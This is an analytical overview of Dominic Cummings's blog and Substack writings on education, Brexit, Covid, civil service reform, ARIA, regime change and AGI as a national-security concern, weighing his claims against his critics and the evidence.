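# Dominic Cummings's Blog and Substack on Government, AGI and National Security

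## Who Cummings is, and what the blog and the Substack contain

Dominic Cummings (born 1971) is a British political strategist. He advised Michael Gove, a senior Conservative, from 2007 to 2014, working from 2011 inside the Department for Education, which Gove ran. He then directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union, which won the June 2016 referendum with 51.9 per cent of the vote. When Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019, he made Cummings his chief adviser in Downing Street. Cummings left in November 2020 after the two men fell out. Many people in Britain know him mainly for driving 264 miles from London to Durham with his family during the first Covid lockdown, and for the press conference at which he defended the trip.

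Since 2013 he has also published essays, often very long, first on a personal blog and since June 2021 mainly on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters. They range from school mathematics to Bismarck, but his recurring complaint is that the people who run governments understand neither the technologies that could ruin them nor the methods that make large projects succeed. Artificial intelligence is high on his list of such technologies, and he repeatedly uses two terms from that field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend.

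### The 2013 essay

Cummings wrote "Some Thoughts on Education and Political Priorities" in August 2013, while he still worked for Gove, and the Guardian published it that October, according to Channel 4 News (2013). A policy blog at the University of Bath describes the release as an engineered leak. The 237-page essay covers subjects from Thucydides, Shakespeare and Lao Tzu to modern genetics. Bald (2013), in *The impulsiveness of Dominic Cummings*, compared it to an answer to the exam question "Write down everything you know".

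Its opening, which the blog Isegoria reproduces at length, starts from the claim that most interesting systems, whether physical, mental or cultural, are complex and nonlinear. Nobody can search through all the possibilities, so unintended consequences dominate and a problem in one place cascades into others. Because politicians have to act inside such systems, Cummings infers that they need some grasp of the mathematics that describes these systems and some knowledge of how people in the past got large, uncertain projects to work. Ordinary schooling separates these two subjects early and rarely brings them back together.

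His remedy is an "Odyssean" education. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann used the word for people who can combine analytical and intuitive thinking. Under Cummings's plan, students between about 15 and 25 would work towards a rough synthesis of mathematics, the natural and social sciences and the humanities, and would also learn to manage complex projects. He contrasted this with Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics, which many British politicians hold. In Bald's summary, his complaint is that the degree gives future MPs a smattering of philosophy and too little mathematics. His favourite evidence was a survey question on the chance of throwing two heads in a row with a fair coin, which is one in four. Sixty per cent of MPs got it wrong.

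In *Q&A*, a long index to his views that he last reorganised in April 2026, Cummings still says that leaders once knew the critical technologies of their day and that almost none do now. His examples of what today's leaders fail to understand are viruses, exponential growth and the scaling hypothesis (the idea that AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power).

Much of the reaction in 2013 concerned genetics. Cummings had drawn on twin studies by the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin to argue that genes account for much of the difference in pupils' performance, and that education policy ignores this. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Advocating Eugenics in the UK Department of Education* called the approach "effectively eugenic" and warned that it was close to affecting policy. In *Bad science, worse politics*, the education scholar Terry Wrigley (2014) accused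 Gove's advisers of substituting elitist ideology for knowledge of education that they lacked. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a given population is due to genes, under the schooling that population already has. It does not limit what better teaching could achieve, and Cummings is unlikely to have thought that it did, since he also called British education "between awful and mediocre" and wanted to rebuild it. Twin studies cannot settle the critics' separate political worry about what officials might do with such figures.

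Others thought the essay was not very good. Wonkhe's *The education policy odyssey of Dominic Cummings* called it rambling and disjointed, and said it was the source of his reputation as a thinker, which the site considers largely undeserved. On the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, *Dominic Cummings an Odyssean education review* found it a poor sketch and scornful of the social sciences. One commenter objected that a reader can always name some important issue an author left out, and that the movement's own books would fail the same test. That seems fair, but it does not answer the point about scorn for the social sciences, and that scorn is awkward in an essay that recommends synthesis.

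### "On the referendum"

By June 2015, a year before the vote, Cummings was writing a numbered series of posts under this title, and he continued it after the result. Its best-known essay, a version of which also ran in the Spectator, explains why Leave won. Cummings begins by denying that the question has a simple answer. He writes that reality has "branching histories, not 'a big why'". Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so a switch by some 635,000 people would have reversed the result. He argues that with a margin that small, many different things could each have been necessary for the win, so it makes little sense to call one of them the cause. A passage reproduced in Strange History (2017) puts the point more bluntly: "Anybody who says 'I always knew X would win' is fooling themselves."

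Cummings thinks large forces put a Leave victory within reach, namely immigration, the 2008 financial crisis and the euro's troubles. He thinks three things the campaign then did also mattered. It stuck to the message "Take back control" and joined it to the claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, which could go to the National Health Service. The figure was gross and left out Britain's rebate, and the UK Statistics Authority called it misleading. The campaign also hired physicists to build models that told canvassers where to go and directed digital advertising. Finally, a small core team kept control of decisions, despite MPs who tried to remove him. He admits that none of this was tested in a controlled way. He wrote that his best arguments have as much empirical support as politics allows, "i.e. not very good objectively", and that most have less. He also allowed that Leave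 might have won despite his ideas.

A rival explanation emphasises much older causes. LSE's *The Brexit car crash* (2020) describes the result as an accident waiting to happen. It takes its method from the historian E. H. Carr, who used a road accident to separate causes that generalise (a drunk driver, bad brakes, a blind corner) from chance (the victim had gone out for cigarettes). Read that way, a slogan or a canvassing model looks rather like chance. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a long history of distrust can explain why any competent campaign could have won nearly half the vote for Leave without explaining what produced the majority.

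In July 2018 the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign money in Britain, found that Vote Leave had exceeded its legal spending limit of £7 million by almost £500,000. It concluded that Vote Leave had worked to a common plan with BeLeave, a small youth campaign that spent over £675,000 with the Canadian firm AggregateIQ, and that Vote Leave should have declared this money as its own. The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000. Vote Leave denied wrongdoing, and dropped its appeal in 2019. Nobody can show that the extra adverts changed the outcome. But AggregateIQ was also Vote Leave's own main digital supplier, and Cummings gives digital targeting a real share of the credit for the result, which, if he is right, makes it harder to treat the overspending as a matter of bookkeeping.

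Cummings has also become less modest about causes. In the *Q&A*, he writes of the referendum "that we won proved the rot" in Westminster. But the win is weak evidence of rot if the result was one of many possible outcomes and something as minor as the weather could have changed it.

The same document explains why the series moved on from Brexit. Cummings had wanted the vote to be an "icebreaker of the revolution", a shock that would force politicians to face how badly the state worked. He saw leaving the EU partly as a way to change how government works, which is the subject of the later posts. In 2017 he wrote about the management of the Apollo programme, and in 2018 about the American research agency ARPA and Xerox's PARC laboratory. In 2019 he wrote about rooms where ministers could see live data while making decisions and, in number 31 of the series, about military AI.

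### The Substack

Cummings opened his newsletter in June 2021, seven months after leaving Downing Street. According to BreakingNews.ie's *Dominic Cummings launches paid newsletter to reveal No 10 secrets*, material on the pandemic would be free, while subscribers paying £10 a month would get accounts of the media, the 2019 election and life "inside No10", along with question-and-answer sessions. The columnist John Naughton, an admirer of the old blog, complained in Memex's *Want to read Dominic Cummings’s innermost thoughts?* that the free posts were more often teasers for the paid ones, and called this clickbait.

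No exact readership figure is public. The most solid evidence, though now old, is *Revealed* (Maher, 2023), a survey of Substack's top earners for the trade publication Press Gazette. It left Cummings off its list because Substack described him as having only "thousands of" paid subscribers, which Maher took to mean between 1,000 and 10,000. At the monthly price, that is £120,000 to £1.2 million a year before Substack's 10 per cent cut. Prospect's *Cummings shots* (2024) put his subscribers "apparently" in the tens of thousands. It may have counted free readers, or the list may have grown in the fifteen months between the two articles.

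The main series is "People, Ideas, Machines", a set of long reading notes. Early instalments cover military innovation and nuclear strategy, and later ones cover the wartime diaries of the British general Alanbrooke, the history of the CIA and the origins of the Cabinet Office. *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* (Cummings, 2026) is about Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore. Cummings has also written a very long chronology of Bismarck's career, essays on what he calls regime change, and shorter topical posts, such as *SNIPPETS 16* (Cummings, 2025), which mix political gossip with planning for a future government.

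Readers who don't pay for the Substack can see Cummings's polemic but miss much of the detailed reasoning that might justify it. The free preview of the Lee Kuan Yew post contains several pages of invective against Westminster and a series of aphorisms, then stops just as the notes on Lee are getting started. *Choice Writings of Dominic Cummings*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, lists his posts on bureaucracy, regime change and start-up government as paywalled too.

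### The Covid accounts

The newsletter's first big disclosure came on 16 June 2021, when Cummings published private messages in which Johnson called Matt Hancock, then health secretary, "totally fucking hopeless". Cummings wrote that removing Hancock was urgent for public safety. According to East Devon Watch's *Cummings texts show Boris Johnson calling Matt Hancock ‘totally hopeless’* (2021), he had hesitated to publish the messages, but Hancock had challenged him to produce evidence. An obvious suspicion was that Cummings was settling scores and had discovered Hancock's failings only after being sacked himself.

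The public inquiry into the pandemic later obtained messages between Cummings and Johnson that refute that suspicion. In an exhibit from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Cummings tells the prime minister in about the second week of May 2020 to think about when to get rid of Hancock, who has "lied his way through this and killed people". So Cummings held the view at the time and pressed it on the one person who could dismiss Hancock. Johnson kept Hancock in post for another year. A hostile message doesn't prove the accusation, and Hancock has denied lying. Hardman pointed out in the Spectator that Cummings's post had not supplied proof of the gravest charge, that Hancock had assured colleagues that hospital patients would be tested before going to care homes.

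In evidence to MPs in May 2021, Cummings read out a text of 25 January 2020 in which he asked Hancock how far he had investigated preparations for a flu pandemic or something like Ebola. Hancock replied that full plans existed. The transcript, House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2021), supports Cummings's repeated claim that the health department falsely reassured Downing Street. It also records him admitting that he failed to follow up, although he was running teams that same month to find flaws in other government plans. The Institute for Government's *The Covid failures according to Dominic Cummings* was sceptical of his apologies, which did not match his style in office, and noted that much of his case against Johnson was disagreement over hard decisions.

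In November 2025 the Covid Inquiry reported on how the government had handled the pandemic. It found that the government had done "too little, too late", in the words of the headline on The BMJ's *Covid inquiry* (2025), and that avoidable deaths had resulted. That is close to what Cummings had been writing since 2021. He still dismissed the Inquiry, which had also criticised his conduct in Downing Street, in a post that month titled "The fake covid Inquiry". In *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, James Phillips, a former government science adviser, backs Cummings's list of the report's omissions and says it matches what he saw himself.

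### The writings as a record

The Covid Inquiry treated the Substack as evidence, and Cummings refers the Inquiry to his posts for further detail in his *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (2023). The exhibits include *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019* (Cummings, 2021), a paid post in which he says that he and his colleagues knew Johnson was "unfit to be PM" before they agreed to work for him. He defends the choice by arguing that the alternative was a second referendum and a Labour government under Jeremy Corbyn, while a constitutional crisis with Johnson in charge offered a "chance to improve science, defence, Whitehall and more". Even the Inquiry's fuller copy of the post stops at that point, with an invitation to start a free trial.

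This is a valuable guide to what Cummings wanted and why, and it is often unflattering to him. It is less reliable on dates, because he calls the 2021 post a draft and adds to and rearranges the *Q&A* over the years, so a sentence in it may be older or newer than those around it. The tone of the recent posts can also be hard to interpret. The New Statesman (2025) reviewed his forecasts of riots and collapse and found it hard to tell the terrified warnings from the gleeful rallying cries.

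Cummings made a damaging edit to a blog post of March 2019 about accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, adding a reference to coronaviruses. At the press conference of 25 May 2020 about his drive to Durham, he cited the post when he said that he had written the year before about "the possible threat of coronaviruses and the urgent need for planning". Reporters checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found that the copies from 2019 did not contain the word "coronavirus". Online Journalism Blog's *How Wayback Machine and a sitemap file was used to factcheck* (2020) describes the method. *Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses* (Manavis, 2020) reported that the blog's sitemap, a file that logs when pages change, dated the edit to 20:55 on 14 April 2020. Cummings had returned to work in Downing Street that day.

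Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* gives the added text. The passage, about an American government audit of laboratory safety, lists several failures: a Defense Department laboratory that sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over twelve years, releases of Ebola and Marburg viruses to less secure laboratories, and two researchers in China who caught SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, from badly inactivated samples and passed it on, with one death in 2004. All of the text Cummings added in 2020 comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), which the original post already linked to and quoted.

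The original post did warn of a pandemic. The Common Reader's *Why I wonder what exactly Dominic Cummings said about pandemics* quotes its warning that research into bird flu that can spread between mammals posed "a real danger of a worldwide pandemic", and its call for new institutions that would reward hard thinking about disasters. The PA news agency, in a check carried by The Independent's *Coronavirus*, found the word "pandemic" 15 times on the blog, but no mention of coronaviruses or SARS in anything Cummings had published online before 2020. He could truthfully have said that he had warned about pandemics, and about laboratory leaks in particular, but his claim about coronaviruses was untrue of the post as it read in 2019.

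Downing Street confirmed the edit the day after the press conference. An unnamed source there defended Cummings by saying that the original version had linked to an article that discussed coronaviruses. It had, but a link to someone else's article is weak support for the words "I wrote". A year later the chair of the MPs' committee read the claim back to Cummings and asked whether the closure of Wuhan had set off alarm bells. Cummings replied that he, "like many people", had talked about the danger before, then discussed the failures of January 2020 without mentioning the edit.

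## Why he thinks governments fail, and what happened when he tried to change one

Cummings blames the failures of government mostly on what it rewards. In "The hollow men II", an October 2014 post that The Political Quarterly describes as a howl against the civil service, he complained of short-termism, poor management and a lack of scientific skill. He made the case more fully in *On the referendum #31* in March 2019, and has since added examples from his time in Downing Street.

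Cummings argues that an official who follows the correct process is safe even if the project fails, while one who skips steps to get a result takes a personal risk, so sensible officials put the process first. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled officials showing him data projects that had taken two and a half years. The work had taken eight to twelve weeks, and people had spent the rest of the time emailing about legal permissions.

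Officials face few consequences when they fail. Cummings told Patel that a defence secretary can dismiss only three people, the advisers he or she brought in, and that only the prime minister can order a senior official removed. Whitehall (the central civil service) therefore promotes what he calls "courtier-fixers", and people who want to build things go elsewhere. In November 2024 he told the physicist Shivaji Sondhi that the modern equivalents of the Manhattan Project's managers are at companies such as SpaceX. He added that the Whitehall of 1795 had more in common with SpaceX than today's Whitehall does.

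On the stock market, somebody who spots an error can get rich by betting against it, which helps to correct the price. Cummings thinks politics has no such mechanism, so mistakes survive. His main example is Covid. He says that afterwards the state honoured many of the people who had been most wrong, lost most of those who had been right, and in effect closed the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that had bypassed normal rules to buy vaccines.

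Many people who dislike Cummings accept much of this description. Farrell wrote in *Assorted Weirdos* that many civil servants would recognise Cummings's picture of incompetent people being promoted and projects failing repeatedly. Advisers to the Labour prime minister Keir Starmer came to similar views, according to the BBC's *Starmer and Dominic Cummings now agree on one thing*. In 2026 the Institute for Government found that the civil service's basic problems had got worse under Starmer, partly because one person was both cabinet secretary and head of the whole civil service.

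*How to reform the civil service* agrees with Cummings that significant parts of the service are badly managed, but differs on the cause. It finds the service more efficient than its predecessors, and suggests that the trouble may lie in relations between officials, ministers, Parliament and the public that have hardly changed since the First World War. Cummings often writes as if the trouble were bad people defending their privileges, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If officials are responding sensibly to their incentives, cleverer officials with the same incentives would behave in much the same way. Some of the pressure comes from outside Whitehall. He complained to Patel that people had brought legal actions against the Vaccine Taskforce for moving too fast, and a prime minister can't remove that risk by sacking permanent secretaries, the officials who head departments.

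### The procurement example

His favourite example is government procurement. In 2019 he put procurement and contracting at £250 billion a year, far more than the gap between the main parties' spending plans at any recent election, and said Westminster hardly discusses it. He says the rules are so slow and complicated that small firms can't afford to bid, while large, well-connected firms profit from the delay. He claimed he could find savings of £350 million a week within days. That would be about £18 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the total.

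The total is about right. The Institute for Government put it at £284 billion in 2018. But this is the whole bill for things like medicines, roads and school meals, and Cummings doesn't estimate how much of it is wasted or list the savings.

Cummings has better evidence on large projects. It comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of megaprojects, whose data show that most of them run late and over budget and that the record has barely improved in decades. But this is also true of commercial projects. Cummings notices this, calls it fascinating, and blames business schools for teaching managers to undervalue competent operations. He may be right, but the commercial record suggests that big projects are hard for everyone, and that the civil service's peculiar incentives explain only part of the problem.

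Covid then showed what can happen when a government suspends the rules. The Vaccine Taskforce did very well. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, before any other Western country, and that speed saved lives. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found a much worse record in the rushed buying of protective equipment. By the end of July 2020, departments had awarded £10.5 billion of pandemic contracts without competition. Suppliers whom politicians and officials had referred to a "high-priority lane" were about ten times as likely to win a contract as other suppliers. The rush therefore helped the well-connected, which is what Cummings accuses the normal rules of doing.

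### The remedies

Cummings takes his remedies from a small number of American successes. The first remedy is systems management, a set of methods for running very large technical projects. It grew out of the Manhattan Project, the US missile programme and Apollo. His heroes are the managers of these projects. General Leslie Groves built the atomic bomb's factories and laboratories at several secret sites at once, General Bernard Schriever ran the intercontinental missile programme, and George Mueller ran Apollo at NASA.

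Using this method, Mueller had teams develop parts of the system in parallel, accepting some waste to save time. He scrapped the cautious plan to test each stage of the rocket before adding the next, and tested the whole rocket together. He replaced monthly reports with daily ones and displayed all the data in a central control room, so people working on one part could quickly see problems in the others.

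Cummings says the American government then "unlearned" all this. The Pentagon pushed Groves out, Robert McNamara's analysts dismantled the successful methods in the name of efficiency, and NASA became an ordinary bureaucracy after Mueller left. His history is a little careless. He says the missile programme started in a panic after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, but Schriever took charge of it in 1954.

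He recommends the ARPA-PARC model for research, which he described in a long post in 2018. President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 in response to Sputnik, according to The Conversation's *ARPA*. From 1962 to 1972, four successive directors of its computing office funded exceptional groups for years at a time and mostly left them alone. One of the four, Robert Taylor, later led the computing researchers at PARC, Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. Together, these groups produced much of the internet and the personal computer. The physicist Richard Jones, in *UK ARPA*, describes the usual alternative, in which scientists compete for funding with proposals that other scientists judge.

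Cummings often quotes Alan Kay, who worked at PARC and complained that most administrators would rather control mediocre work than have brilliant work they can't control. But Kay also admits in his memo on the subject, VPRI (2004), that the principles behind ARPA and PARC have "proven elusive". That is awkward for Cummings, who wrote in 2019 that governments need only apply the old lessons to get massive savings for free.

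The biochemist Terence Kealey goes further and argues that PARC flourished because the government had cut ARPA back, which released good researchers into industry. Kealey thinks a British ARPA would take scarce scientists away from companies that could use them better. His argument is more convincing as a warning about timing than as an objection to ARPA, since ARPA had spent the previous decade funding the work that made those researchers worth hiring.

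The third remedy is the seeing room, which Cummings described in June 2019, a month before he entered Downing Street. The name comes from the computer designer Bret Victor. In *Seeing Spaces*, Victor and Hellman (2014) imagined workshops where makers could watch what was happening inside the thing they were building, replay its past behaviour and compare possible versions of it. Cummings combined this idea with the physicist Michael Nielsen's work on "cognitive technologies", tools that let people think things they otherwise could not. The introduction to his post, which *High performance government* reproduces, contrasts such a room with the ordinary Cabinet rooms where ministers faced the crises of summer 1914 and October 1962.

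In a normal meeting, a minister deciding whether to build a railway reads a paper with a single forecast and argues with colleagues about the conclusion. In a seeing room, the forecast would be a working model on the wall, beside live data on costs and progress. The minister could see which assumptions matter, adjust the expected number of passengers, and see how the result changes. Officials who disagreed would have to say which number they thought was wrong.

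The Conversation's *What if we ran society not based on the market* cites Project Cybersyn as a precedent. The project was an attempt in the early 1970s to help manage Chile's economy with computers, and it was not fully operational before the 1973 coup. The article also identifies the main weakness of using simulations to choose policy, which is that they are useful only if they capture cause and effect, and such models are very hard to build. A room full of screens can make a bad model look authoritative, although it does make a good one easier to question.

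### From famous projects to ordinary government

These cases give limited support to conclusions about government in general, because Cummings picked them for their success. To know whether small teams do better when they are free of rules, one would also have to count the small, free teams that failed, and few people write biographies of those. Cummings partly concedes this in his January 2020 job advertisement, where he notes that scholars can draw statistical lessons from failed megaprojects but not from successful ones, because the successes are so rare. He also asks whether people like Groves and Mueller are rarer than winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize for young mathematicians. If they are, a government can't get their results by copying their methods.

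His examples also had unusually clear goals. People can agree on whether a bomb works, but they disagree about what a good school or a fair benefits system would be. The 2019 essay includes some evidence for this objection, because it quotes at length a *Science* article on systems engineering in China in which a researcher named Gu says that methods that had worked for rockets did not work for more complex social problems. Freedman (2022), in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong*, similarly complains that the successes Cummings admires are technical programmes that ran with little public scrutiny, and that none is a major social reform.

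NASA, whose largest programme was Apollo, took more than 4 per cent of US federal spending at its peak in the mid-1960s, and a government can afford only one or two projects on that scale at a time. Cummings praises the handshake deals of that era and reports Mueller's later view that under current law Apollo would be possible only as a secret programme. He takes this as proof that the law is bad. But the law also lets losing bidders, journalists and courts find out where public money went, and Cummings says little about how they would do so without it.

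A narrower but still important claim survives. A small team with a strong leader and direct backing from the prime minister can do far better than a department when the task is urgent, technical and easy to recognise as done. The Vaccine Taskforce is good evidence that this works in Britain, but most of what government does is not this kind of task.

### "Weirdos and misfits"

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after Johnson won a majority of 80, Cummings advertised on his blog for people to help change Downing Street. He wanted data scientists, software developers, economists, policy experts, project managers, communications specialists, junior researchers and, most famously, "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". Mathematicians and physicists would need outstanding degrees or equivalent achievements, and should be ready to discuss papers on subjects such as predicting chaotic systems and the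 frequency of wars. His suggestions for the "weirdos and misfits" included artists, people who had never been to university and characters from William Gibson's novels. He said Westminster needed "genuine cognitive diversity" rather than more talk of identity from Oxbridge humanities graduates.

Cummings asked applicants to send a one-page letter and a CV to a Gmail address and to commit to at least two years. He said he would "bin" within weeks anyone who didn't fit. One junior researcher would be his assistant and would have to give up weekday dates and many weekends. He also said he wanted to make himself largely redundant within a year.

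A New Statesman writer asked what programs the recruits were supposed to write, and whether policy changes would depend on the output. The data specialist Jeni Tennison (2020) noted that the blog post offered no roles for coordinating departments or helping them to change. She thought it described an insular team that would come up with ideas at the centre and impose them through "genius, personality and authority", though she allowed that such a team might be good at challenging plans and bringing experts together.

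The advertisement's best-known recruit, Andrew Sabisky, lasted only a few weeks. He described himself as a superforecaster, someone unusually good at predicting events. In February 2020 journalists found old comments in which he had claimed that black Americans have lower average intelligence than white Americans. In a 2014 comment on Cummings's own blog, he had suggested compulsory long-term contraception to prevent a "permanent underclass". He resigned on 17 February and blamed media hysteria. Cummings's advertisement had called for a bonfire of "Human Resources", but an ordinary HR check would have found those comments.

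*How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020), a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation based on 17 interviews, reports that a second recruit left quickly because of his views, and calls the two hirings the post's only tangible result. That seems too harsh, because the plan for a technical team at the centre of government outlasted both recruits.

### 10DS and the control room

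That team was 10DS (10 Data Science). According to the Bureau's interviewees, Cummings wanted every department to send live data to Downing Street, so that the prime minister could see which ones were doing badly and make policy accordingly. This would also have moved power away from the Treasury, which now supervises departments mainly through their budgets. Lloyd, in *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, doubted that the prime minister's office should run such a unit.

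Covid made the plan more urgent, but also showed how little of it was in place. Downing Street wanted a detailed feed of NHS performance data, but Simon Stevens, who ran the NHS in England, resisted, and it ended up with a simpler version. In October 2020 the national testing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it was using Excel spreadsheets. Somebody had warned Downing Street about this danger months earlier.

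The closest thing to a seeing room opened that September at 70 Whitehall, after Johnson rejected an earlier plan for a mission control in 12 Downing Street, according to The Independent's *How will Dominic Cummings’ Nasa-style Whitehall command centre work?*. Elliott, Swinford and Kempsell (2020) reported in *Warnings from a whitewashed room as Dominic Cummings launches new mission* that its screens showed a PowerPoint presentation of the government's priorities at the launch. Cummings left Downing Street ten weeks after the launch.

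10DS continued after he left. Guido Fawkes' *No 10 to beef up Cummings's data unit* (2021) reported that it was recruiting the following February for work on high-speed rail and climate targets. In his November 2024 conversation with Sondhi, Cummings said that one of the documents Starmer signed on his first day as prime minister authorised the "destruction of this team". He said that the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates Whitehall, was dismantling it and pushing its people out.

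Cummings produced no document to support his claim, and 10DS was not destroyed. In 2025 Rachel Sylvester reported in the Observer that it was about to receive 20 "innovation fellows", outside technologists whom Starmer's chief of staff, Morgan McSweeney, wanted to bring into government. Cummings may still have been right that officials tried to shrink the team and that good people left. In May 2026 he made a similar claim about the Office for Investment, which was also created while he was in Downing Street. He wrote that it had been "sidelined, scuppered and shuttered", although Starmer's government had expanded it in 2024.

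Sylvester also reports that about 1,500 officials entered McSweeney's competition for ideas about AI, and ten of them passed the maths test.

### ARIA

His most lasting success is probably the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's attempt at an ARPA. The plan appeared in the Queen's Speech of 2019. In March 2021 Cummings told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that he had made such an agency a condition of working for Johnson. The committee had just called the proposal "a brand in search of a product", because the British agency had no customer, whereas ARPA had the Pentagon.

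Parliament passed the ARIA Act in 2022, and the government gave the agency an initial £800 million. The Act is close to what Cummings wanted. It lets ARIA favour research with a high risk of failure, and ministers cannot abolish the agency for ten years. ARIA is exempt from the usual procurement rules and from the Freedom of Information Act. It hires programme directors for a few years at a time, and they choose a field and decide whom to fund. Its projects include brain implants that might treat Parkinson's disease and depression, programmable crops, and robot hands as dexterous as human ones.

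It has also paid for research into solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Thomas (2026), in a report for the campaigning organisation ETC Group, attacks this work and asks whether the agency is "geopolitical grift". ETC Group opposes many new technologies on principle, so its verdict on the science is not surprising. Its complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because geoengineering could affect people far outside Britain, who have an interest in knowing how a public body decides to fund it.

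It is still unclear whether ARIA works. ARPA's computing funding took a decade or more to show its full value, and ARIA made its first large grants only in 2024. ARIA has outlasted the science department that sponsored it. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and, according to the Institute for Government, moved science and innovation into an enlarged business department.

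### Regime change

Cummings told Patel that his decisive argument with Johnson came in the first week of January 2020, when he wanted to use the new majority to rebuild Downing Street around long-term priorities and Johnson wanted to make peace with the media. He concludes that a prime minister has enough legal authority to overcome Whitehall but almost never chooses to use it. Since then he has written less about improving the civil service and more about regime change, by which he means replacing ministers as well as the people, institutions and rules that run the state.

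In *Heart of Power*, Cummings (2025) applies this to the Cabinet Office. Its founders agreed that it must not control personnel, advise the prime minister on policy or interfere with ministers' responsibilities. Over a century it came to do such things anyway, and he now wants to close it. He argues that a government cannot keep its promises to voters while the old institutions remain, because they will sabotage it "consciously and unconsciously". By June 2025, in *Westminster must fall* (Cummings, 2025), he was calling the whole regime cancerous, including the parties, universities, courts and media.

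His model for a replacement is Lee Kuan Yew, who built a new governing class in Singapore almost from nothing after the British left. In a May 2026 essay, Cummings treats Lee as a better guide to domestic policy than Bismarck because Lee had to deal with modern health care, welfare and foreign investment. He thinks a party could win a large majority in Britain with some of Lee's ideas, including recruiting the most talented people into government, building infrastructure, using the navy to stop small boats, and giving people personal health and welfare accounts that they could leave to their children tax-free. He answers the objection that Singapore is tiny by saying that Deng Xiaoping applied its lessons to China.

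A more serious objection is that Lee's party has governed since 1959 and has severely restricted political freedom. In *The rage of Dominic Cummings*, a long New Statesman essay, Merrick (2025) says Cummings pays far less attention to this than to Lee's results. Merrick compares Cummings with Curtis Yarvin, an American writer who wants to gut the bureaucracy and doubts that democracies can achieve lasting change.

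Merrick is also alarmed by what Cummings now writes about violence. In 2025 Cummings claimed that a small but growing number of people in the intelligence services and special forces were discussing Britain's "slide into chaos", including fighting between ethnic gangs. He offered no evidence that readers could check. He has also become much harsher about immigrants, writing of arrivals from "the most barbaric places on Earth". Merrick points out that Cummings blames Johnson for the high immigration of 2021 to 2024, and so leaves out his own time in office.

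Cummings's position is less extreme than this might suggest. He presents civil conflict as a danger that the present regime is creating, and says he wanted democratic control of immigration partly to "kill off extremism". He wants able people to win an election and take over Parliament. He told UnHerd that Britain's unwritten constitution makes real change easier than in America or the rest of Europe, because of the powers a prime minister already has. ARIA and 10DS both outlived his time in government, so Merrick is wrong that it left no permanent mark.

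Still, the plan depends heavily on the character of one person. Cummings wants a prime minister strong enough to remove officials, ignore the media and override the Treasury. He came close to having one in 2020, when the prime minister had a large majority and faced a national emergency. But Cummings had thought him unfit for the job before agreeing to work for him. He concludes that the next prime minister must be better. But a constitution also has to work under a bad prime minister, and some of the obstacles Cummings wants to remove exist for that reason.

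## Why he treats AGI as a national-security problem

Cummings's worry about AGI follows from his view of government. In *On the referendum #31*, published in March 2019, he argues that states are slow to use new technology well and careless with the dangerous technology they already have. He expects them to race for AGI anyway, once they see how much power it might bring.

### Project Maven

The post starts with a success, Project Maven. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, set it up in April 2017 to get AI into use against Islamic State within six months of receiving funds. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The analysts counted cars and people on screen and typed the totals into spreadsheets, and Maven was supposed to automate the counting.

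None of Maven's six founding members was an expert in AI. They first found partners in companies and universities and among the analysts who would use the software. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software. In a normal Pentagon purchase, one organisation decides what a system must do, another develops it and a third puts it into service, and each finishes before the next begins. Maven's team did these jobs in parallel and had analysts try each version, so it found its mistakes early. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December, just over six months after the project started.

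Cummings takes this account from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He concludes that the Pentagon had the right technology but lacked the right organisation, and that beating its own bureaucracy was harder than beating the enemy. He compares Maven with the tank. Britain and France had tanks after the First World War, but German officers worked out how to use them.

Maven is good evidence about AI that already works elsewhere. Companies already had software that could recognise objects in pictures, so the main obstacle was getting it to analysts. Maven is much weaker evidence about AGI, which nobody knew how to build in 2019. The passages Cummings quotes also describe success in terms of speed and users' praise, and include no figures for how often the software miscounted. He also leaves out an obstacle that better management could not easily remove. Google, which had supplied some of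 Maven's AI, said in 2018 that it would not renew the contract, after thousands of its employees protested.

This is awkward for his wider programme, because if fear of a rival pushes America and China to build fast teams outside their bureaucracies, military AI will advance more quickly. Cummings sees this, and says it would be ironic if the two countries relearned systems management only to arm themselves. But he has no method for making governments more capable that would help only peaceful projects.

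### The nuclear analogy

Cummings uses nuclear weapons as evidence of how states look after dangerous technology. American crews have loaded the weapons onto an aircraft by accident and left it unattended. A bear once set off a false alarm. A US national security adviser once considered what counterattack to recommend, then learned minutes later that the warning was an error. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that a cyberattack could make commanders lose trust in their information and their control of their own forces.

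America and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch on warning, so their leaders would have only minutes to tell an attack from a false alarm. Cummings thinks AI will make such crises faster and more confusing. He also concludes that leaders who neglect nuclear safety are unlikely to be managing anything else well.

Cummings told Patel in 2023 that, while in government, he had spent much of 2020 in bunkers discussing Britain's nuclear weapons with officials, and that the truth was "absolutely horrific". He said that officials had neglected safety for years and that tens of billions of pounds of future costs did not appear in the public accounts. He thinks secrecy lets such failures last longer. Because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot check his account.

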